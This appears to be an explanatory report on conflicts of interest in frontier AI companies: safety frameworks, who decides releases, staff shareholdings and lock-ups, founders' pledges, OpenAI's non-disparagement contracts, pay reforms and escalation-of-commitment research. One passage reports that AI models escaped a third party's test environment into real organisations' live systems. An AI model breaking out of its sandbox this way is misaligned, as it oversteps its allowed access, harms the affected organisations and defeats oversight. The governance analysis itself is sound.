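# Staff pressure and conflicts of interest in AI companies

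## Who decides what in an AI company, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They largely decide for themselves how dangerous a new model is and what to do about it. Many of the people who help make those decisions hold shares in the company, have built their careers on its models, and have friends at rivals, funders, testing organisations and regulators. Each of these ties gives a person something to gain or lose from a decision that should depend on the risk to the public.

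Here, "escalation" always means pushing a capability programme (the work of training and deploying more powerful AI models) to go faster, grow larger or continue despite warnings. The word has a similar sense in writing about arms races and failing projects, where it means more speed, more money and more risk. Most offices use it in a nearly opposite sense, for passing a problem up to someone with more authority, which tends to slow things down. We use "raising a concern" for telling a manager, a board, an authority or the public about a risk. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a doubtful course because one chose it, is a possible cause of escalation and not another name for it.

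### Safety frameworks

A safety decision is a choice to train, use internally, release, delay or withdraw a model in view of its risks, or to change the rules for such choices. Companies write most of these rules themselves. A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version paired levels of capability with safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Such a promise is attractive because the company sets the conditions for going ahead before it has a finished model to sell.

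OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. Models with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and they need adequate safeguards before deployment. Models with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and they also need adequate safeguards during development.

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents, according to GovAI. The frameworks still go beyond what the law requires in places, and the company that wrote those extra rules also interprets them and can change them.

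### Five decisions

A large training run commits a developer long before anyone can test the result. Capability researchers choose the data, algorithms and scale, and forecast what the model will be able to do. Contractors supply some of the material, from written examples to simulated tasks for the model to practise on. Safety and security staff advise on whether the company could protect and control the product, and executives allocate the computing power and set the date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, showed how much freedom executives have in November 2026, when he announced that pre-training (the long first stage of training) of the company's next frontier model would start in January instead of November. According to Amodei, in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident caused the delay; the company had raised its own standard and was moving more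 than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. It still accepted that something had moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version), internal experts assess a model's risks and draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether the assessment is adequate. The testers need capability researchers' knowledge, because poor prompting makes a model look weaker than it is. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques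 for drawing out a model's abilities, though it put the risk of a substantial underestimate as low. Interpreting test results has since come to depend more on judgement. In February 2026 the company placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold for automated AI research, and conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Outside evaluators add a second opinion on the tests, under conditions the developer sets. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a Risk Report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. It will also arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Contractors' own equipment can also create risk. *Who Can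 Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had got out of a third party's test environment and into the live systems of real organisations.

Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it, and internal use has drawn less public attention than release. A new model can write code and run experiments for its successor, so the capability researchers who built it are also among its keenest users, and a long review keeps them from using it. Safety staff assess the model before internal use and monitor what it does afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. The public learns of such a model later, if at all. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal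 model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also began an experiment in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic's own managers decide which work qualifies. Contractors have had little say over internal use. That may change, since Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both committed their companies in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

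Executives make the final decision on whether to release a model, which is the decision outsiders see. Capability researchers repair the model's faults and know what it can do for customers, safety staff build and test the safeguards, and outside evaluators may report on both. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. Executives can also use their authority to hold back a release. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing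 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up.

A study of release decisions alone would miss a lot. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. This is an argument about institutions rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to study the earlier decisions too. A researcher with a stake in the outcome may have influenced it months before the release meeting, through a choice that nobody regarded as a safety decision at the time.

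The last of the five decisions is whether to change the rules for the other four. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Safety staff and capability researchers provide knowledge of what is dangerous and what is feasible but have no formal vote. About once a year, an outside contractor checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

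Anthropic put nine versions of its safety policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them after 23 February 2026. Version 3.0 ended the company's commitment to meet its safety standards regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on. But version 3.2, two months later, gave the trust the power to demand external review and to approve the reviewers. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence of anyone's motives, and each revision has to be judged on its content.

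### Primary and secondary interests

In all five decisions, the people who supply the evidence and the people who decide have a stake in the programme. Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for this situation. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, typically money. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) stresses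 that most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

Applying the definition to an AI company takes an extra step, because an AI executive also has duties to investors and so has no settled primary interest, as a doctor does. But a developer that publishes a safety framework has stated the purpose of its safety decisions. Anthropic describes its purpose as making sure that, from the standpoint of the world at large, the benefits of its models exceed their costs. For those decisions, the primary interest is therefore a sound judgement of risk and benefit to the public, and an employee's own gain is secondary. The company's duty to earn a return belongs in a different category. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* calls a situation with two conflicting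 duties a "conflict of obligation", in which neither duty has priority in advance.

Saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of wrongdoing. The term refers to circumstances that experience has shown to be risky, and the conflict exists whether or not the person ever acts on it. If the prospect of stock options does distort a decision, Thompson treats that as a different offence, possibly negligence or dishonesty. He leaves motives out because investigating them would be intrusive and would usually fail, since any serious decision involves several considerations and the people making it do not fully know their own motives.

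A public dispute over Anthropic in October 2026 supports his point. The critic Nathan Calvin listed choices that seemed to favour speed, including about $500 billion in computing deals and the abandoned commitment to pause. Amodei answered with choices that had put the company at a disadvantage, such as the delay of its Mythos model, and pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of those too. The blogger thezvi, who recorded the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, saw no nefarious scheme in the company's choices but thought that circumstances had forced several of them. Outsiders have no way to settle such an argument about motives, but they can establish who held what stake when a decision was made.

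People with conflicts of interest often reply that others should judge the decision and ignore the interests behind it. Thompson answers that those affected often cannot judge the decision, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This applies with some force to AI, where much of the evidence about an unreleased model stays inside the company.

Conflicts also vary in severity, depending on how likely the undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer or closer, or the person has more discretion. A laboratory technician has less discretion than the scientist in charge, and so usually has a milder conflict. The potential harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. An engineer with a large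 shareholding and no say over release has a milder conflict than an executive with the same shareholding who makes the final decision.

### Five kinds of interest, and the problem of belief

Five kinds of secondary interest recur in AI companies. Financial interests include shares, pay and, for a contractor, the next contract. A career interest is a stake in promotion or in the survival of one's team. Reputational interests concern a person's standing. For example, a researcher who has publicly called a method safe would rather not see it fail. Personal interests arise from friendship, family and loyalty to former colleagues. Ideological interests arise from convictions about what AI will do to the world and who ought to build it.

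Conflict-of-interest rules mostly address money. Thompson thinks money is easier to measure than other interests, and so easier to regulate fairly, but does not think it is more corrupting. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook* describes non-financial conflicts as permeating academic research. Anthropic's minimum conditions for external reviewers bar financial interests, family and romantic relationships, and shared homes, but do not mention friendship or past employment.

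It is doubtful whether a sincere belief in the mission counts as a conflict of interest. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has called its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. An employee who accepts this always has a reason to favour pressing ahead, because any delay may hand the lead to someone less careful. The belief could affect judgement much as a shareholding does, because it pushes in a predictable direction and the person may not notice.

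The objection is that such a belief is a view about the primary interest, not a private gain. The employee wants AI to go well for the public and has a theory of how to bring that about. Opponents have theories too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. If conviction counted as a conflict of interest, he and Amodei would both have one, and a rule that disqualified them both would leave hardly anyone to decide. Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung warn that overzealous rules discredit legitimate ones. Their example, given by Harvard's Ash Center, is an economist who was barred from working on student loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do.

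The objection is right that a sincere belief is not by itself a conflict of interest, but people at AI companies usually also have ties that make their beliefs harder to give up, and those ties can be a conflict. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that nobody could build AI safely. An outside academic who reached that conclusion would face some embarrassment, but a senior employee might lose a fortune, a job and a circle of friends. The employee's stake in keeping these is a secondary interest in the ordinary sense, and it is a motive to go on believing that AI can be built safely.

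A company can require staff to disclose or sell their shares, but it can counter their convictions only with argument and with colleagues who don't share them. Recruitment may reduce the number of such colleagues. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's staff joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.

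The existence of an interest does not show when it changes what a company does, or in which direction. A faster programme can raise the value of shares and open up senior posts, which favours escalation, but a disaster would destroy both, and a reputation for caution is also worth protecting. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the training delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock that same day, so the cause cannot be isolated. Evidence of influence would have to come from decisions that plausibly would have gone otherwise without the interest, such as cases where people with and without a stake read the same test results differently, or where executives changed course after pressure from staff. Such cases count equally whether the pressure led to a delay or a launch.

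## How shares and pay give staff a stake in safety decisions

Money is the easiest of the five interests to measure, and at an AI company much of it comes as shares. Staff usually receive a cash salary plus either restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, or options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. For top executives, the shares are worth more than the salary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Dario Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, most of it in stock and option awards.

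### How staff turn shares into money

Employees come to own these shares gradually, commonly over four years, through a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves early forfeits any shares that have not yet vested. A researcher who falls out with management over a safety decision may therefore lose years' worth of shares along with the job.

Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell, because they have no public market and the company usually restricts private sales. Companies address this with tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff can sell at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 sale in which Anthropic itself bought the shares. Current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 per cent of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a price that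 valued the company at $61.5 billion. In October 2025 Reuters reported a larger sale at OpenAI, in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI was also preparing a share sale when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

The company decides when such a sale happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell. This gives it power over people whose shares vested long ago, including former staff.

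Staff who kept their shares did very well. According to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, roughly fifteen times the valuation in the 2025 sale. Each old share gained less than that because the company issued many new ones in between, but employees still had a financial reason to stay and wait for the next model.

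A stock market listing replaces the share price set by the company with a public one and eventually lets staff sell when they like. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that it sold its shares at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has also filed for a listing. Altman has said that the company delayed it to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If so, OpenAI's leaders postponed a payday for themselves and their staff for safety. A company can also have commercial reasons to wait, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

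A lock-up is a period after a listing when insiders may not sell their shares, and Anthropic's ends in stages. Financial Express reported the schedule from the prospectus shortly before the company set its share price. The dates below count from the prospectus of 18 November, and the quantities are the most that holders could sell, not a forecast of sales.

| When more shares become eligible for sale | Maximum number |
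|---|---|
| First trading day | 316 million |
| Four dates from 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | 1.3 billion |
| Six stages after the 2026 annual results | 4.1 billion |
| Five stages after the first-quarter 2027 results (the first stage by 17 May 2027 at the latest) | 4.8 billion |
| Six stages after the second-quarter 2027 results | 3.1 billion |
| After the third-quarter 2027 results, or by 18 November 2027 | 1.9 billion |

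The early stages cover directors and officers other than the founders, current and former employees, consultants and some other shareholders. Many employees still cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The seven co-founders, who wait longest, may transfer up to 29 per cent of their locked shares after the first-quarter results or the 180th day, whichever comes first, and the rest up to six months later. They also sold some stock in the listing. Business Today put the planned sales at about $260 million each, which would leave every founder with more than $18 billion at the top of the advertised range.

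### What a delay costs a shareholder

With a public price, anyone can estimate what a safety decision might cost an insider. If a company postpones a model and its shares fall as a result, then

personal cost of the delay = shares held × share price × expected percentage fall × fraction not irrevocably given away.

Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each Anthropic co-founder at the end of September 2026, including some options and other rights. At $74 a share, the midpoint of the advertised range, a 10 per cent fall would cost a founder with 242 million shares about $1.8 billion, or $0.36 billion if the founder had already irrevocably given away 80 per cent of them. An employee with 50,000 shares would lose $370,000. These losses would be larger at the final price of $83.

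| Holder | Value of shares at $83 | Cost of a 10% fall | Cost if 80% is irrevocably given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founder with 242 million shares | $20.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Employee with 50,000 shares | $4.15 million | $415,000 | $83,000 |

The founder's loss of $2.0 billion is more than a hundred times what Amodei earned in 2025. Any incentive in a chief executive's annual pay, such as a bonus for meeting safety goals, is tiny compared with that loss.

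The 10 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation because nobody knows how far a given delay would move the price, or even in which direction. The rise in Anthropic's shares after news of its training delay did not settle this. Prices also move a lot for other reasons. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two sessions later, by Canelakes's figures, which took about $5.8 billion off the value of a founder's holding. By the following Tuesday they had dropped below the listing price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. With swings that large, an insider could not confidently tell afterwards what a delay had cost, but a decision-maker can still fear a fall beforehand.

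How much shareholders make depends on the share price when they can sell. A dip in January 2027 that reverses by spring costs a founder nothing, because the founder cannot sell before then. It could cost an employee who plans to sell on the first permitted date to buy a house. The lock-up therefore gives ordinary staff more reason than founders to avoid short-lived bad news, while founders have more to fear from falling behind competitors for good.

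The formula also leaves out each person's influence over the decision. An engineer with $415,000 at stake and a 1% chance of changing the decision has an expected gain of about $4,000 from arguing for speed, which is little financial reason to start a dispute. A founder has more money at stake and far more influence, so the financial conflict is most severe among a few people at the top. Employees lower down matter more when they act together or when they produce the evidence executives rely on.

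### What the charitable pledges change

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their personal shares. If the pledges were irrevocable, the last column of the table would apply to the founders. However, according to Canelakes, Anthropic's listing documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The pledges may be entirely sincere, and breaking them would be embarrassing because the founders have repeated them in public several times. But the formula counts only what a person can no longer take back, so a founder who has pledged but not yet given anything away still faces the full $2.0 billion loss.

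Even an irrevocable gift reduces a founder's financial interest in the company by less than the table suggests. Economists often assume that how much a loss hurts depends on the fraction of a person's wealth that is lost. A founder who gives away 80 per cent of their wealth and keeps nearly all the rest in Anthropic shares still loses about 10 per cent of what remains when the share price falls by 10 per cent. On that assumption, the loss hurts as much as it would have before the gift, although it is far smaller in dollars. Selling the remaining shares and holding other assets would reduce the founder's interest more reliably.

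A donor who hopes to spend $16 billion on global health or AI safety has a reason besides personal comfort to keep the share price up. That reason may be the stronger one, because a second house adds little to a first, while a second billion dollars for vaccines may save nearly as many lives as the first. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price, so a 10 per cent fall would take about $11 billion from the causes they mean to support.

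Anthropic's programme for other employees increases this effect. About half the staff take part, and the company matches donated shares one for one, or three for one for longer-serving staff. If an employee with 50,000 shares gave away half of them under the three-for-one match, charities would receive 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the listing price. If the price then fell by 10 per cent, the employee would lose about $208,000 and the charities $830,000. Donating would halve the employee's personal interest in the share price but add a larger interest on the charities' behalf.

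Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 listing price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. Staff who care about the fund's work therefore have another reason to welcome a higher share price.

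Founders who pledge shares to charity still have a reason to favour safety decisions that raise the shares' value, just as they would if they kept the money. The pledge does not make that interest improper, and it is surely better for the public that a charity receives the money than that a founder keeps it. Giving away shares also need not reduce a founder's power. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that a founder can part with 98 per cent of the shares held at the listing and still help direct the founders' controlling vote.

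### What founders have written about money

Litigation occasionally reveals whether people think about their financial stake in a company, which the size of the stake does not show. In Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission that he had funded. The court papers include private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, wrote in 2017, when the founders were arguing with Musk over control and whether to set up a profit-making company. In one, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, he wrote that taking the non-profit away from Musk would be wrong.

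OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context, and that Musk had demanded majority ownership and control. Even if both points are true, the notes show that a founder weighed his own fortune while thinking about how to structure the company. The notes are about ownership, date from years before OpenAI had a commercially important model, and contain no decision about whether a model was safe to release. They are evidence of a financial motive, but showing that it changed a safety decision would require a similar record from the time of that decision.

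### Shares as a price for silence

All shareholders risk a fall in the share price, but until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts meant that staff could also lose their shares for criticising the company. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares.

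Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which put all his vested shares at risk. The New York Times later valued them at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said they made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. He stood to lose them because of his own decision rather than a fall in the market, and he would have borne the loss alone. An employee who delays a model by raising a concern might lose a tenth of the value of their shares, but every other shareholder would share that loss.

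After the report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but it weakens the claim that he had nothing to do with the arrangement. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the agreements were mutual. It also said it would remove the language from its exit papers.

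The documents Vox published had also let OpenAI exclude former staff from tender offers. In a private company, that power could be nearly as effective as cancelling their shares, since people who cannot sell their shares cannot turn them into cash. A public listing removes most of that power, because former employees can sell to anyone once the lock-up ends.

OpenAI's arrangement threatened staff directly, but shares may also discourage people from speaking when no contract requires silence. In the best-known test of this, *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) studied companies accused of misstating their accounts. Ordinary employees are often the first to notice such fraud, and they hold stock options that lose value if it becomes public. During the misreporting, the accused companies granted more options to staff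 below the top executives than other companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more of these options were less likely to face a whistleblower.

The finding fits the idea that share-based pay buys silence, but the researchers did not assign options at random, so there may be other explanations. A company that inflates its profits also inflates its share price, which may make options a cheap and popular form of pay even if the company is not trying to silence anyone. Employees with many options may also think better of their employer and fail to recognise the fraud. The study may also understate the effect, because its sample contains only companies that somebody eventually accused. If options silenced everyone at some other company, the researchers could not have counted it.

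The result may not apply directly to AI companies. AI staff often hold larger stakes than the employees in the study, and outsiders know less about the products, so silence could matter more. But accounting fraud breaks a known rule, and an employee who finds it has documents to show, whereas a concern about a model is usually a judgement about something that has not happened yet, on which honest colleagues disagree. The study also measured whether people reported wrongdoing, not whether they pushed for speed. It gives reason to suspect that large shareholdings suppress some warnings at AI companies, but does not show how many.

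### Two replies from shareholders

Shareholders argue that they should want safe products too, because a company whose model caused mass harm could lose its customers, its licence to operate and most of its value.

Shares give staff a financial reason to support a safety delay only if it reduces the risk of disaster enough to outweigh the fall in the share price. Suppose that a delay would lower the share price by 10 per cent and a disaster would wipe it out. An owner who cared only about money would choose the delay if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, but would go ahead if it cut the chance by only 2. The public might well prefer to wait even then, because it would bear most of the harm, while a shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth. Owning more shares does not change which choice pays better, but it makes money weigh more heavily against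 conscience, reputation and other concerns.

Owners' fear of loss has not reliably protected the public in other industries either. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting the activist shareholders who had raised the problem at its annual meetings. The owners eventually bore a financial loss, but the risk of it had not made the company act on the early warnings. Anthropic does warn investors in its filing that some of its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

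The other reply is that a warning is more credible from someone who stands to lose by giving it than from someone with nothing at stake. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up most of his family's wealth was good evidence that he meant what he said, though it could not show that he was right.

An invented example shows the drawback of this credibility. Suppose that assessors without shares object to 80 per cent of dangerous models and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of safe ones. Assessors with shares are more reluctant, and object to 50 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones. An objection from a shareholder is then much stronger evidence of danger, because it is 25 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, compared with 8 times for an assessor without shares. But the shareholders approve half the dangerous models, while the others approve only a fifth, so a shareholder's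 approval is weaker evidence that a model is safe. A company that wants to catch dangerous models should prefer assessors without shares, even though they raise more false alarms.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on risks from advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape the character of its models. When a critic pressed him on the shares he would receive, Carlsmith agreed that they created a real conflict of interest. He said it could distort what staff believe about risk, and could also lead a person who saw the risk clearly to choose what was best for shareholders. He thought the conflict was most serious for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. In his view, refusing shares would remove much of the problem, though an employee paid only in cash might still keep quiet to protect their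 salary.

He nevertheless planned to accept the shares for the time being. The money could fund donations, give him security, help his family and free him to pursue his own projects later. He also doubted that expecting safety staff to refuse shares would do good, since safety jobs would then pay less than jobs building more capable models. He left open the possibility of giving up the shares if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed.

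Carlsmith was unusually candid about his own interest, and the worry about recruitment is serious. The plan to decide later is the weak point. Once the shares have vested, he will have to judge whether owning them distorts his decisions, when he has more to lose. A commitment made on joining to sell on a set date or after a specified event would avoid leaving that judgement to him.

### Changing how companies pay

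The most direct remedy is to pay the people who assess risk entirely in cash. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company already applies this principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A cash rule for assessors would extend it to the people who supply the evidence.

Anthropic could afford to pay the staff who assess risk in cash instead of shares, even while spending enormous sums on computing. The common objection is that young companies pay in shares because they are short of cash. Replacing $600,000 a year in shares for each of 1,000 people would cost $600 million a year in cash, but only some of Anthropic's 5,300 employees assess risk, and for 100 of them it would cost $60 million. The company took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua, and then raised tens of billions more in its listing.

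Fair pay is harder to arrange. A cash sum equal to a share grant's value on the day it is made may look poor three years later if the shares have risen tenfold, and good assessors may leave for jobs that carry shares. Companies could set the cash somewhat higher to make up for the lost chance of a windfall. They would also have to decide who counts as an assessor. A capability researcher who helps draw out a model's abilities influences the result without belonging to the safety team, and someone who transfers from another team arrives with old shares that they would have to sell. Cash pay is well worth adopting for assessors, but its largest gap is that it doesn't change the interests of executives. If an assessor with no shares reports to an executive with $20 billion of them, the evidence may improve, but the person weighing it has the same interest as before.

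An Anthropic founder could sign a binding contract now to transfer shares to an independent charity as soon as the lock-up allows. The charity should then sell the shares gradually and invest in other things. Otherwise the founder would still have an interest in Anthropic's share price through the charity. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, outside investors who fund Coefficient Giving, did something similar in 2025 when they transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit organisation so that they would not profit personally, according to KSL. A binding transfer would cut a founder's personal financial stake by up to 80 per cent, and outsiders could verify it. The founder would still have the remaining fifth, a vote and a wish to see the charity well funded, but this would be clearly better than a pledge the founder can withdraw.

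Pre-set selling plans mainly reduce the incentive to time announcements around share sales. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rule 10b5-1, insiders can fix a schedule of sales in advance if they hold no important unpublished information when they set it. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, and it would stop an executive from selling just before announcing that a model had failed a safety test. The executive would still want a high price on each scheduled day, and might put off bad news until after it. Small, frequent sales weaken that temptation. If a founder sold 242 million shares in equal parts over 24 months, a 10 per cent dip that lasted for one month's sale would cost about $84 million instead of $2.0 billion. A lasting fall would still reduce the value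 of every unsold share, so selling plans do little to weaken the incentive to avoid a delay that lets a competitor overtake the company for good.

Bank regulators in Britain and the European Union require banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and allow banks to recover money after misconduct. Deferred pay is meant to ensure that a banker who sells a bad loan still has something to lose when it fails. An AI company could likewise hold back part of an executive's pay until several years after a model's release, when more of the model's harms would be known.

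If the company defers shares, the executive stays exposed to the share price for longer, and so keeps the preference for going ahead shown in the earlier arithmetic. Deferring a fixed sum of cash is better, because the sum would not grow if the company won the race, and the executive would lose it if an outside investigator found that the company had ignored its own safety framework. To offset $20 billion in shares, the sum would have to be implausibly large, so deferral suits department heads and safety executives better than founders.

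Deferring pay also gives the employer control over money that a person has already earned, which is what gave OpenAI power over Kokotajlo. A contract that defers pay should list every ground for forfeiture, state that resigning or criticising the company can never be a ground, and leave the decision to someone outside the company.

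## How careers and reputations bind people to a programme

Even employees paid entirely in cash have a stake in the capability programme, because their promotions, their teams' survival and their reputations in the field all depend on it going well. Someone who has argued for a training run for a year would also have to admit a mistake to stop it. Most research on these ties comes from business schools, accountancy and the history of nuclear weapons, and very little comes from AI companies.

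### Persisting with a doubtful choice

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment on escalation of commitment. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company in decline. About half of them chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million for research and development, while the rest learned that someone else had chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had got worse, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the divisions.

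In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division to fund and seen it fail gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who had seen their choice succeed gave it only 46.0 per cent. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report these figures in *Escalation Bias* and point out a weakness in the design. The students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more, so nobody can say that they chose wrongly. It is more telling that, among students who saw the same failure, those who had made the original choice put more into the failing division than those who had not. Staw suggested that they were trying to justify their choice.

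Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Armstrong and colleagues adapted the exercise to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 people. On average, participants put 54 per cent of the money back into a choice that had done badly and 55 per cent into one that had done well. All of them had made the first choice, so this did not test the effect of responsibility. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), did test it, using a Polish translation of the original materials and another 365 people. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. However, Staw's students had justified their choice in writing, which may have made them more attached to it, and the researchers left out this step. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating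 Escalation of Commitment* (2025) gave Staw partial support.

Responsibility had a clearer effect when people played for real money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) used a card game based on poker, in which players paid a rising price to see each new card or quit the round. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each. They were more likely to carry on when they, rather than the computer, had placed the earlier bets. Two further experiments showed that this made their decisions worse. However, the bonuses were only a few euros, and no careers were at stake.

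Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may find it easier to admit losses they did not cause. They may also want to admit them early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of this research, a statistical summary of many studies, that compares the rival explanations. One explanation is that people stay with a project because they liked it better from the start. According to Doerflinger and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a small effect of this preference, too weak to account fully for the effect of responsibility. It also found that people who had made the first decision themselves persisted no more than people to whom the experimenter had assigned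 it. This is a problem for the theory of self-justification, because people should persist more when their responsibility is real.

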